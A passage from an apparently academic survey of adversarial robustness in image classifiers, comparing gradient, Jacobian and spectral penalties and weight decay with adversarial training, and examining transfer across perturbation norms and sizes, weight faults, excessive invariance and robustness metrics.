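A more recent result suggests that the activation function was part of the earlier difficulty. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz and Wang (2024) found that gradient penalties work poorly with ReLUs but well in vision transformers, which use smooth activation functions. With a smooth function, the slope at an image depends on the behaviour nearby, so a penalty at that point controls more of its surroundings. On ImageNet, their method reached 52% robust accuracy, compared with 56% for three-step adversarial training, and used 60% of the computation. They also improved robustness without penalising gradient size, by concentrating the gradients on object edges.

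That is far closer to adversarial training than any result for weight decay alone on natural photographs. It is still about ten points below the best adversarially trained ImageNet model on the RobustBench leaderboard, which scores 62.1%. This comparison is approximate because the architectures and attacks differ.

A gradient penalty also restricts what a model can fit. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), which studies defences against corrupted training data, proves that for kernel methods a stronger penalty always leaves a larger training error. In linear regression, the penalty merely strengthens ridge regularisation, so it differs from weight decay only when the model is non-linear in its inputs.

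### Penalising the Jacobian

One can also penalise the gradients of the class scores, which do not shrink when the model becomes more confident. The objective in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* is

mean of L(x) + (λ_J/2) · mean of ‖J(x)‖²

with the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. The trainer can lower this penalty by scaling all the scores down, but doing so increases the ordinary loss on correctly classified images.

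The exact calculation requires one backward pass for every class, a thousand for ImageNet. The paper avoids this by choosing a random vector v of length 1 for each image and using the identity

‖J‖² = C · average of ‖v·J‖²

where C is the number of classes and the average is over random directions. One random direction per image worked almost as well as the exact calculation in a test on MNIST. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual there, and about twice as long with an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10.

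On MNIST, the penalty reduced the Jacobian norm to 1.1, a quarter of its value with weight decay, and left clean accuracy at 99.0%. The resulting network tolerated random noise better than any other network in the comparison. It also resisted PGD and a minimum-norm attack better than an adversarially trained network did.

The last comparison does not show that Jacobian penalties can replace adversarial training. The adversarially trained baseline used single-step FGSM examples with ε drawn at random between 0 and 0.01, while the PGD attack could change pixels by up to 32/255, or about 0.125. A baseline trained with a suitable ε would have been much harder to beat. Adding the penalty to adversarial training gave further gains, as adding weight decay does.

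The Jacobian penalty was less useful against a natural change in the data. On digits from the US Postal Service, the paper's MNIST networks had an accuracy of 80.4% without regularisation, 81.3% with the Jacobian penalty and 83.3% with weight decay. Combining both with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, gave 85.7%. Lower sensitivity to small changes around the training images evidently does not give tolerance to every kind of difference between inputs. For someone who cannot say what changes to expect, this favours weight decay, but only slightly, because the evidence comes from one pair of digit collections.

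### Limiting each layer

Spectral methods return to the weights but control a more relevant property of them. A matrix that stretches a hundred directions by 1 has the same Frobenius norm as one that stretches a single direction by 10 and removes the rest. Weight decay penalises them equally, although an attacker can exploit the second far more. Spectral normalisation rescales each weight matrix so that its spectral norm is at most a chosen value b:

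W ← W · min(1, b/‖W‖)

With L layers, the Lipschitz constant is then at most b to the power L. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by W and its transpose gives an estimate of the spectral norm with little computation, although applying this to convolutional layers takes some care.

Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) added this constraint to adversarial training in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*. They proved that the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images depends on the product of the spectral norms, among other quantities. On CIFAR-10, the constraint improved the robust test accuracy of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, by 9 points with single-step L2 training, 11 points with multi-step L2 training and 4 points with training based on the Wasserstein distance. Test performance improved in almost all their experiments on three datasets.

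These gains are larger than the roughly five points that ordinary weight decay adds to adversarial training, but the two figures are hard to compare because AlexNet is an old network that overfits heavily. The gains also come from adding spectral normalisation to adversarial training. Farnia and colleagues cite earlier work in which such constraints helped networks trained on clean images, but that is a weaker claim than saying the constraints match adversarial training.

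The constraint has the same limitation as weight decay in a network without biases, since dividing every layer by a constant does not move the decision boundary. It therefore helps only if training finds a different function within the limit. Batch normalisation can also undo the constraint, because dividing by σ restores whatever scale the constraint removed. The guarantee is for L2 perturbations. To convert the earlier example's margin of 0.35 into an L∞ margin for a CIFAR-10 image, we divide it by about 55, which gives less than 2/255.

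### Is this still an indirect method?

Penalties on the input gradient are hard to describe as an alternative to optimising robustness. The trainer has to choose a norm, and the coefficient of the penalty is the ε of adversarial training. With the finite-difference estimate, the objective for one example is

L(x) + (ε/h) · [L(x + hd) − L(x)]

If h equals ε, this becomes L(x + εd), the loss in single-step adversarial training. A smaller h estimates the slope more accurately but gives less information about the loss at distance ε. The method is therefore a more local form of adversarial training that requires less computation.

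The Jacobian penalty is less direct, because it uses neither the labels nor an attack, and its coefficient does not correspond to any particular ε. However, it penalises exactly the quantity that determines how much small L2 perturbations change the scores. Spectral constraints are less direct still, because they do not use the training images, but they are meant to limit the effect of the worst perturbation. Weight decay is the only penalty considered here that makes no reference to the input, and in a deep network it also has the weakest connection to the input margin.

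## Whether robustness carries over to other norms, sizes and faults

Adversarial training requires choosing a norm and a bound ε in advance, so anyone who can't predict which perturbations will occur needs to know how well the trained network tolerates perturbations outside that bound.

### What an L∞ ball leaves out

For CIFAR-10, the L∞ perturbations up to 8/255 form a box with 3,072 dimensions. A perturbation at a corner of the box changes every value by 8/255 and has an L2 length of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. But the largest L2 ball inside the box has a radius of 8/255, about 0.031, because the whole length of an L2 perturbation can be a change to one value. If an image's L∞ margin is 8/255, its L2 margin could be anywhere between 0.031 and 1.74.

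The table compares three bounds in common use on CIFAR-10.

| Bound | Largest change to a single value | Largest equal change to every value |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| L2, 0.5 | about 128/255 | 2.3/255 |
| L1, 12 | 255/255 | 1/255 |

None of these balls contains another, and increasing ε doesn't solve the problem. The L∞ box contains every L2 perturbation of length 0.5 only if ε is at least 0.5, and at that size an attacker can turn any image uniform grey. With any ε below 1, the box excludes a change of one value from 0 to 1, so L∞ training does not guarantee robustness to L0 attacks. A network may still resist some perturbations outside the box, but only experiments can establish that.

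### The MNIST network trained at 0.3

Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against L∞ perturbations of up to 0.3 and invited other researchers to attack it within that bound. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, attacked it without that bound, using EAD, which searches for perturbations with small L1 and L2 norms. They computed the perturbations on three undefended networks and applied them to the defended one. With perturbations averaging 34 in L1, 94.5% of the attacks succeeded. PGD reached 99.9%, but only with ε = 0.8 and perturbations averaging 270 in L1. The EAD perturbations changed some pixels by almost the full range, well beyond the 0.3 bound, but were concentrated on far fewer pixels than PGD's.

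In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) tested the same network with many attacks in each norm, including some that need no gradients. The table gives the median distance, the perturbation size at which accuracy falls to 50%. The rounding network is an undefended network that first sets every pixel to 0 or 1.

| Norm | Undefended network | Rounding network | L∞-trained network |
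|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| L2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| L0 | 9 pixels | 11 pixels | 4 pixels |

Changing four pixels fooled the L∞-trained network on half the images, while the undefended network withstood changes to about nine pixels. Schott and colleagues also say that the L2 perturbations needed to fool the L∞-trained network are no larger than those for undefended networks. That slightly overstates its weakness, because at an L2 distance of 1.5 it kept 35% accuracy, compared with 8% for the undefended network.

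In L∞, the trained network's median distance was no better than the rounding network's, although the trained network was more accurate at a perturbation size of 0.3 (88% against 64%). Rounding works because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so MNIST may exaggerate how narrow L∞ robustness is.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) found that the L∞-trained network learned something close to rounding. Most filters in its first layer had very small weights, but three each had a single large weight and stayed inactive until a pixel exceeded a threshold of 0.3 or 0.7. An L∞ attack of 0.3 cannot push a black pixel past the lower threshold, but an attack that makes larger changes to a few pixels can.

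The thresholds also make this weakness hard to find with gradient attacks. The gradient is zero below a threshold, so PGD cannot use it to choose which pixels to raise. When Tramèr and Boneh trained such a network themselves, it kept 78% accuracy under PGD with an L2 bound of 2, but only 14% under an attack that does not use gradients.

Schott and colleagues also built a classifier that tolerated several kinds of perturbation without training on any attack. It fits a separate generative model to each digit and chooses the digit whose model best explains the image. Its median distances were 2.3 in L2 and 22 pixels in L0, but only 0.23 in L∞. Adding rounding raised the L∞ distance to 0.44 and the L0 distance to 36 pixels, but lowered the L2 distance to 1.3. Ordinary gradient attacks do not work on this design, so these distances may overstate its robustness. A preliminary version reached only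 54% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### A proof that some robustness is exclusive

Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for some data, no classifier can withstand both L∞ and L1 perturbations. In their example, each input has one strong feature that equals the label, +1 or −1, with a fixed probability, say 95%. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean η times the label and standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the sign of the sum of all 10,000 gives the right label 97.7% of the time.

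An L∞ perturbation of 2η, here 0.04, can shift every weak feature to the distribution of the other class, and an L1 perturbation of 2 can reverse the strong feature, x₀. After the L∞ attack, a positive example has a strong feature typical of the positive class and weak features typical of the negative class. A negative example looks the same after the L1 attack. Any classifier must treat the two alike, so it can only gain accuracy against one attack by losing accuracy against the other. Its accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%, so their average is no better than guessing.

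The theorem holds for every classifier regardless of how it was trained, so the trade-off also applies to classifiers trained with weight decay. In the example above, very strong squared L2 decay pushes the classifier towards the class-mean classifier, which has about 93% accuracy under the L1 attack and 6% under the L∞ attack. A classifier that uses only x₀ has 95% accuracy under the L∞ attack and 0% under the L1 attack.

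Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar, slightly weaker result for L∞ perturbations and small rotations or shifts of the image. They don't claim that real images follow this pattern. The proof requires perturbations large enough to make the two classes indistinguishable, and a single classifier may do well under both attacks when the perturbations are smaller.

### How much carries over in trained networks

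To see whether real networks show the same conflict, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against one norm at a time and against several together. For the combined training, they computed an attack in each norm and trained on whichever raised the loss most. The MNIST bounds were 0.3 in L∞, 10 in L1 and 2 in L2. The CIFAR-10 bounds were 4/255 in L∞ and about 7.8 in L1. The last column gives the share of images that the network classified correctly under every attack.

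| Data and training | Clean | L∞ | L1 | L2 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, L∞ | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| MNIST, L1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, L2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| MNIST, combined | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | 0.0% |
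| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | – | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | – | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10, combined | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | – | 61.1% |

On CIFAR-10, robustness carried over much better from L1 to L∞ than from L∞ to L1. An L1 ball of radius 7.8 contains all L∞ perturbations only up to about 0.65/255, so this overlap cannot explain most of the protection at 4/255. L1 training may therefore be a better choice than L∞ training when only one norm can be used, at least at these bounds.

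On MNIST, adversarial training on L1 or L2 perturbations gave almost no protection against L∞ perturbations. But the L∞ bound of 0.3 allowed much larger perturbations. Changing every pixel by that amount gives an L2 norm of 8.4, over four times the L2 bound used in training.

Combined training worked better than training in any single norm. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 61.1% of the images correctly under both attacks, but it could have reached 66.2% if it had matched, in each norm, the network trained in that norm alone. On MNIST the shortfall was nearly 20 points. Tramèr and Boneh attribute part of the shortfall to the network learning thresholds again, which made the L1 and L2 attacks used in training too weak.

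### Perturbations larger than the training bound

An attacker can exceed the training bound even without changing the norm. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with different L∞ bounds and tested each network under 20-step PGD at every bound.

| Training ε | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
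|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |

The networks kept some accuracy when the perturbation exceeded the training bound. The network trained at 2/255 was 61% accurate at twice that size and 29% at four times. Hou and Liu stress that each network does best at its own training bound, but several of the differences are small. The network trained at 8/255 loses accuracy most slowly as the perturbation grows, and at 4/255 it is slightly more accurate than the network trained at that bound.

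The decline can be much steeper on other data. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a WideResNet trained at 1/255 kept 32.1% accuracy at 4/255 but only 3.5% at 8/255. Even with a larger training bound of 8/255, the network that Addepalli and colleagues trained with PGD lost most of its accuracy at 16/255.

Instead of fixing ε, the trainer can draw it at random during training. Hou and Liu's network, trained with ε varying between 0 and 8/255, averaged 71.2% accuracy over the five test sizes, compared with 69.8% for the network trained only at 8/255. At 8/255, it was about four points less accurate than that network. The gain in average accuracy is modest, and the trainer still has to choose the maximum ε.

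Hou and Liu's main proposal is a network that takes ε as an extra input and uses it to rescale and shift its internal features. On CIFAR-10 it reached 93.9% accuracy on clean images and 45.2% at ε = 8/255, so one network did roughly as well as a collection of specialists. But on Tiny-ImageNet its WideResNet version reached only 21.8% at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for the specialist. The design is also of limited help when the size of the attack is unknown, because someone has to supply ε.

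Training at a very large bound may fail altogether. When Sharma and Chen retrained the MNIST network with ε = 0.3, its accuracy under attack was 91%, but with ε = 0.4 its accuracy fell to 11.35% on both clean and attacked images. This is exactly the share of 1s in the test set, so the network had probably learned to output "1" for every image.

Sharma and Chen find the failure understandable, since such large perturbations are plainly visible. But the task is still possible at ε = 0.4. The rounding version of Schott and colleagues' generative classifier had a median L∞ distance of 0.44, so it classified at least half the images correctly at 0.4 under the attacks they tried. The training method failed at a smaller ε than the 0.5 needed to erase the information in the images.

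### Attacks that nobody trained for

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) studied two kinds of attack in addition to those limited by the usual three norms. One warps the image smoothly, and the other changes its JPEG encoding, the compressed form in which cameras usually store pictures. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes against each attack at several sizes.

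Training against strong warping improved accuracy under strong warping but reduced it under every other attack. L2 training was slightly worse than L∞ training under L∞ attacks but better under all the others. Robustness can appear to transfer well at small perturbation sizes but fail to transfer at larger ones, so testing at one size can mislead.

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, the same group (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) built a larger test suite, adding attacks that optimise artificial fog, snow or a striped noise pattern to cause mistakes. They score a network against an attack by adding up its accuracies at six perturbation sizes and dividing by the sum of the best accuracies that training against that attack achieves. A score of 100 therefore means that the network does as well as networks trained against that attack. The "unforeseen" score averages the results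 for L1, warping, JPEG, fog, snow and striped noise, none of which the networks below saw in training. The training bounds are on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ score | L2 score | Unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
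| L∞, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L∞, 8, and L2, 2,400 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |

Adversarial training with larger L∞ bounds made the networks less robust to unforeseen attacks, even though their L∞ scores rose or stayed high. Someone who tested only against L∞ attacks would have mistaken this for an improvement. The result is evidence against simply raising the bound ε to prepare for unknown perturbations.

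Geometry may help explain why L2 training transferred better. The images have 150,528 values, so an L2 bound of 2,400 allows a change of about 6 to every value, or much larger changes to a few values. An L∞ bound of 8 allows a slightly larger change to every value, but no value can change by more than 8.

L2 training raised the score from 14.0 to 50.7 and helped against every attack except fog, so Kang and colleagues seem too pessimistic when they conclude that existing defences provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks. The network was still only about halfway to what specialists achieve. Training on L2 and L∞ together took twice the computation and added almost nothing.

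Some methods improved the score without training on attacks. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of altered images, raised a 50-layer network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing clean accuracy. Training on roughly a billion images raised a larger network's score from 13.4 to 19.0. These gains are much smaller than those from L2 adversarial training.

### Covering several norms together

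Advocates of adversarial training can reply that two norms may be enough to cover many others. For a linear classifier, this follows from the dual norms. Suppose that an example has a margin of at least ε∞ in L∞ and at least ε₁ in L1. Its score s is then at least ε∞‖w‖₁ and also at least ε₁ times the largest absolute weight, ‖w‖∞. Multiplying the two conditions and using the inequality ‖w‖₂² ≤ ‖w‖₁ · ‖w‖∞ gives

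s ≥ √(ε₁ · ε∞) · ‖w‖₂

The L2 margin is therefore at least √(ε₁ · ε∞). For Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 bounds, this is 0.35, whereas the L1 margin alone guarantees 0.14 and the L∞ margin alone 0.016. The same argument gives a guarantee for every norm between L1 and L∞. The L1 margin also covers some L0 attacks, because a perturbation that changes seven values between 0 and 1 has an L1 size of at most 7, which is within the L1 bound.

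Tramèr and Boneh found that their deep networks behaved somewhat like linear models. When they attacked the combined CIFAR-10 network with blends, such as half of an L∞ perturbation plus half of an L1 perturbation, accuracy fell only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Blends of L∞ perturbations with rotations and shifts did more harm, lowering the accuracy of networks trained against both kinds from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Robustness to each kind of perturbation separately therefore does not guarantee robustness to mixtures.

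Recent models still lose a lot of accuracy when the attacker can choose the norm. *Auto-ART* tested ten models from the RobustBench leaderboard and found that accuracy under each model's worst norm averaged 23.5 points below its L∞ accuracy. L1 attacks consistently did the most damage to models trained against L∞ attacks.

*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) trains a network made of several specialised parts and sends each image to the parts that suit it. On CIFAR-100, the network classified 18.2% of images correctly under attacks in all three norms, compared with 15.9% for the better of two earlier methods. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the figure rose from 37.5% to 39.7%. Both gains are about two percentage points, and most CIFAR-100 images are still misclassified under attack in at least one norm.

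Researchers have started to test regularisers and optimisers in this setting, mostly as additions to adversarial training. *S2O* (2026) adds a regulariser based on second-order statistics of the weights to multi-norm training on CIFAR-10, and claims the best accuracy against all three norms at two sets of bounds. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a procedure that picks a norm at random for each batch and can use SGD, Muon or AdamW, a version of Adam with true weight decay. Neither paper tests whether a regulariser or optimiser can replace adversarial training.

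The closest test of gradient descent with weight decay alone comes from Kang and colleagues, who trained an ordinary network by SGD with a decay coefficient of 0.0001. It scored a poor 14.0 against the unforeseen attacks in their suite, but that coefficient is conventional and far below the values Galloway and colleagues recommend. A fair test would run networks with several strengths of decay through the same suite. Smaller experiments give some reason for optimism, since decay improved tolerance to swapped pixel values and L2 decay helped a linear model against a few-pixel attack.

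Even a broad set of synthetic tests covers only some of the inputs a classifier may receive in use. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) uses twelve attacks across three norms as well as common corruptions. It cites earlier evidence that, in networks trained from scratch, robustness to synthetic corruptions was only weakly correlated with robustness to natural changes in the data.

### Faults in the weights

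Adversarial training may also affect tolerance to faults inside the network. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel trained a small network with three convolutional layers on MNIST. They trained some copies for another five epochs on clean examples and PGD examples with ε = 0.3. Then they set randomly chosen weights to zero, 10% at a time, to imitate hardware in which stored weights become stuck.

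The adversarially trained networks lost clean accuracy at lower fault rates than the ordinary ones, and the gap became noticeable once more than 20% of the weights were faulty. Without faults, the adversarially trained networks classified 98.4% of clean images and 91.2% of PGD images correctly. With 40% of the weights at zero, these figures fell to 70.4% and 60.5%. With 80% at zero, accuracy was close to chance. Earlier work on fully connected networks also found that adversarial training made them more sensitive to changes in their weights.

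The averages come from only five runs, and at some settings the standard deviation exceeded 30 points, including 31.1 points for the 70.4% average. Networks from which Dangarikar and Merkel had first removed the smallest 40% of the weights kept 93.6% at the same fault rate, but the variation is too large to establish that removing weights helps. The adversarially trained networks also had five more epochs of training than the ordinary ones, which could account for part of the difference.

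Dangarikar and Merkel suggest that adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the data and that faults push it back. The thresholds that Tramèr and Boneh found are another possible explanation. If a network depends on three large weights in its first layer, random faults in 40% of the weights will leave all three intact only about one time in five. Accuracy would then vary greatly depending on which weights failed, as it did here. Nobody has checked whether these networks learned such thresholds.

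In a linear classifier, a weight stuck at zero has the same effect as an input stuck at zero, because their product is zero either way. A classifier that relies on a few inputs is therefore vulnerable to both faults. Squared L2 decay should help because it spreads the weight over inputs that carry the same information, such as the copied pixels of the enlarged MNIST images, so a single fault removes only part of their contribution. Dangarikar and Merkel used the same decay coefficient for all their networks, so their experiment does not test whether decay also helps in deeper networks.

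## What counts as tolerance when no bound is set

Any grid of pixel values between 0 and 1 is a valid image, so an attacker with no bound can turn a picture of a frog into a picture of a truck by adding the difference between the two. A classifier that still labelled the image "frog" would then be wrong. Tolerance to perturbations of any size can therefore mean, at most, keeping the original label for as long as it stays correct.

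### Where labels start to change

Risse and colleagues measured the distance from images in several datasets to the nearest image of another class. The table gives the smallest such distance for three of those datasets.

| Dataset | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 3.03 | 19.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 3.61 | 130.8 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.90 | 31.5 |

Any classifier has to trade accuracy against robustness once the perturbation size reaches half the distance between the two closest images with different labels, because the point midway between them is within reach of both and can have only one label. In L∞ distance, this size is about 34/255 for CIFAR-10 and about 9/255 for the traffic signs. Some researchers conclude that the trade-off for CIFAR-10 starts at about 0.25, which is too high.

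At those sizes only the closest images conflict, but at 0.5 they all do, because every image is within reach of uniform grey. The classifier gives grey a single label, so an attacker who replaces each picture with grey defeats it on every image of the other classes. With ten equally common classes, no classifier can keep more than 10% accuracy against L∞ perturbations of 128/255.

Perturbations much smaller than these distances can change a label, since people may see a new class in an image that no dataset contains. Risse and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect MNIST classifiers to tolerate 0.3. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) asked people to label digits altered within such bounds. For each of 100 test digits, they searched for the most similar digit of another class, allowing small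 rotations and shifts, and altered the original to look more like it. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a label counted as changed if at least 70% of those who saw the digit agreed on a new one.

| Perturbation | Automatic | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| L0, typically 25 pixels | 55% | – |

A bound of 0.4 lets a careful attacker change the correct label of most digits, and the usual bound of 0.3 allows this for about a quarter of them. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which L∞ perturbations of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet, a perturbation of 16/255 could make a cat look like a shower-curtain print.

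### Models that respond too little

Tests of robustness usually count only errors of sensitivity, in which the prediction changes although the correct label does not. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, described errors of invariance, in which a network keeps its prediction when the correct label changes. They could alter the class content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing a network's hidden activations, and gave the cross-entropy loss as one reason.

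A network that rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 tolerates L∞ perturbations of nearly 0.5 on black-and-white digits. But an attacker can turn a 1 into a 4 by adding strokes in a grey just below 0.5. A person sees the 4, while rounding erases the new strokes and leaves the 1. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows pairs of digits that look quite different to people but become identical after rounding.

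The same paper gives an artificial example in which the data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier estimates the radius from only 490 coordinates. It is almost perfect on ordinary test points. An attacker can shift some of an outer point's length into the ten ignored coordinates, which keeps the point on the outer sphere but makes the classifier place it on the inner one. This attack fails on inner points, but adding enough length in the ignored coordinates moves an inner point to the outer sphere without changing the prediction. A test only for errors of sensitivity would therefore find nothing wrong with the inner class.

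Tramèr and colleagues then tested trained models on the automatically altered digits that people labeled differently from the originals. The table shows how often each model's prediction matched the new human label. The generative classifier is the one Schott and colleagues built for MNIST.

| Model | L0 | L∞, 0.3 | L∞, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| L∞ adversarial training, 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
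| L2 adversarial training, 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Generative classifier | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Generative classifier with rounding | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Every defended model did worse than the undefended one. The success rates above imply small samples, of only about 21 images in the middle column and 37 in the last. Some entries also test a defence outside the bound it was built for, so they do not count as breaking it.

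One network in the study has a proof that it keeps the original label for at least 87% of test digits under any L∞ change up to 0.4. The proof is correct, but the label it guarantees is wrong for many of the study's examples. On all 100 automatically generated examples at that bound, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human label only 63% of the time. It matched the human label on 12% of the examples made by hand.

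Adversarial training starts by specifying which perturbations a model must withstand, so its defenders can reply that the bound was too large. That reply works for the certified case, but networks trained at only 0.2 also did worse than an undefended network on the altered digits at 0.3 and above, so the insensitivity evidently extends past the training bound.

Choosing a better bound is also difficult. Suppose the nearest image of another class lies at distance 2 from x, while a harmless shift of the whole digit has size 5. A bound below 2 excludes the shift, but a bound of 5 requires the classifier to mislabel the nearby image. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that avoids this problem is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because one could use such a distance to label any image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

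MNIST may permit excessive robustness because some of its features predict the label without defining it. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and still does so after L∞ changes of 0.4, but an 8 drawn with thin strokes is still an 8. Adding random rotations and shifts during training made networks match the human labels more often, but those trained for large perturbations still matched them less often than an undefended network did. None of these experiments varied weight decay, so it remains open whether strong decay causes the same problem.

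### Leads at very large perturbations

Jacobsen and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust in the ordinary sense. On ten equally common classes, its accuracy is 10% at every perturbation size and in every norm. Attacks regularly push working classifiers below that. In the comparison by Risse and colleagues, the adversarially trained network fell to 8% and a network trained for wide margins in several norms fell to 9%, both at 8/255, a perturbation size that papers on CIFAR-10 ordinarily use.

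The constant-classifier baseline weakens any claim based on where two robustness curves cross. Under PGD, the small network with weight decay overtook the WideResNet at a perturbation size near 40/255, where neither was much better than the constant classifier. People have also misread CIFAR-10 images altered by smaller perturbations than that.

The attack may explain part of the crossing. According to Galloway and colleagues, it took 20 steps of 2/255 each, so it could move a pixel at most 40/255 from its random starting point. Raising ε above 40/255 therefore mainly makes the starting point noisier. The small network already tolerated random noise well, and its lead may reflect that more than tolerance to the worst perturbation.

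Their result for swapped pixels does not have these problems, because the small network scored higher while both networks were still far above 10% and people could still recognise the pictures.

### Information in wrong predictions

In their fault-tolerance paper, Galloway and colleagues proposed a measure that might allow for label changes without asking people to relabel images. It is the mutual information between the predicted label T and the true label Y:

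I(T; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T)

H(Y) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the true label before one sees the prediction, and H(Y|T) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For the house numbers in SVHN, H(Y) is 3.2 bits, slightly less than log₂ 10 because some digits are more common than others. A constant classifier scores zero bits at every perturbation size because its prediction never reduces the uncertainty.

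They plotted this information for 1,000 test images against the signal-to-noise ratio, defined in decibels as

20 · log₁₀(1 + ‖x‖₂/‖δ‖₂)

The ratio is about 21 dB for a perturbation with a tenth of the image's norm and 6 dB for one with the same norm as the image. It approaches 0 dB as the perturbation grows.

On clean images, the network with weight decay started at 2.50 bits of information (90% accuracy) and the one without at 2.75 bits (94%). When an L2 attack pushed each digit towards the next, information dropped by about 0.50 bits with decay and 0.75 bits without, and Galloway and colleagues take the smaller drop as a sign of greater robustness. But subtracting these drops gives a minimum of about 2.0 bits for both networks, so the one with decay retained no more information under attack. The slopes are better evidence for decay, because information fell and recovered more gradually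 in the network that used it.

Information can recover while accuracy stays at zero because the errors become systematic. Once the network labels every digit as the next one, each wrong prediction identifies the original digit. H(Y|T) is then zero and the information reaches the full 3.2 bits, more than on clean images.

Galloway and colleagues infer that such predictions are correct, because the attack has turned each image into a genuine member of the target class. The measure alone cannot establish this, since a faint, noise-like perturbation that reliably produced the target label would also give 3.2 bits. Someone has to look at the images to tell the two cases apart. Galloway and colleagues did, and judged that people would probably read the target digit in almost all the examples they show, but they did not ask independent labellers.

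The curve also depends on the attacker's aim. When attacks pushed each image towards all nine wrong labels in turn, information fell to zero and then rose to about 0.2 bits. It rose because the model stopped predicting the original label, so each prediction ruled out one digit. If all ten digits were equally common, ruling one out would provide log₂(10/9), or about 0.15 bits. Among the perturbations plotted this way, only random noise reduced information and accuracy to zero together.

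The experiment compares a network trained with weight decay to one trained without it. It includes no adversarially trained network, so it cannot rank weight decay against adversarial training. The comparison is also incomplete at the largest perturbations, because the gradients of the network without decay vanished before the attack could produce perturbations that large.

### Averages, medians and whole curves

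Galloway and colleagues suggested in the weight decay paper that a practitioner might choose the model with the largest area under all its robustness curves. If a curve covers the full range of perturbation sizes, its area is the average input margin, with misclassified images counted as zero. Accuracy at sizes where the label may no longer be correct therefore counts heavily. Over L∞ sizes from 0 to 1, a constant classifier has an area of 0.10, compared with 0.031 for a classifier that is perfect up to 8/255 and always wrong beyond it.

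The problem affects published figures. In Khoury's comparison of optimisers, the area divided by the range of ε was between 0.02 and 0.06 for ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks under L∞ attacks, below the 0.10 that a constant classifier would have scored. Differences among those networks are therefore weak evidence about useful robustness. The area is more informative if it covers only values of ε below the point where labels start to change, and if clean accuracy is reported with it.

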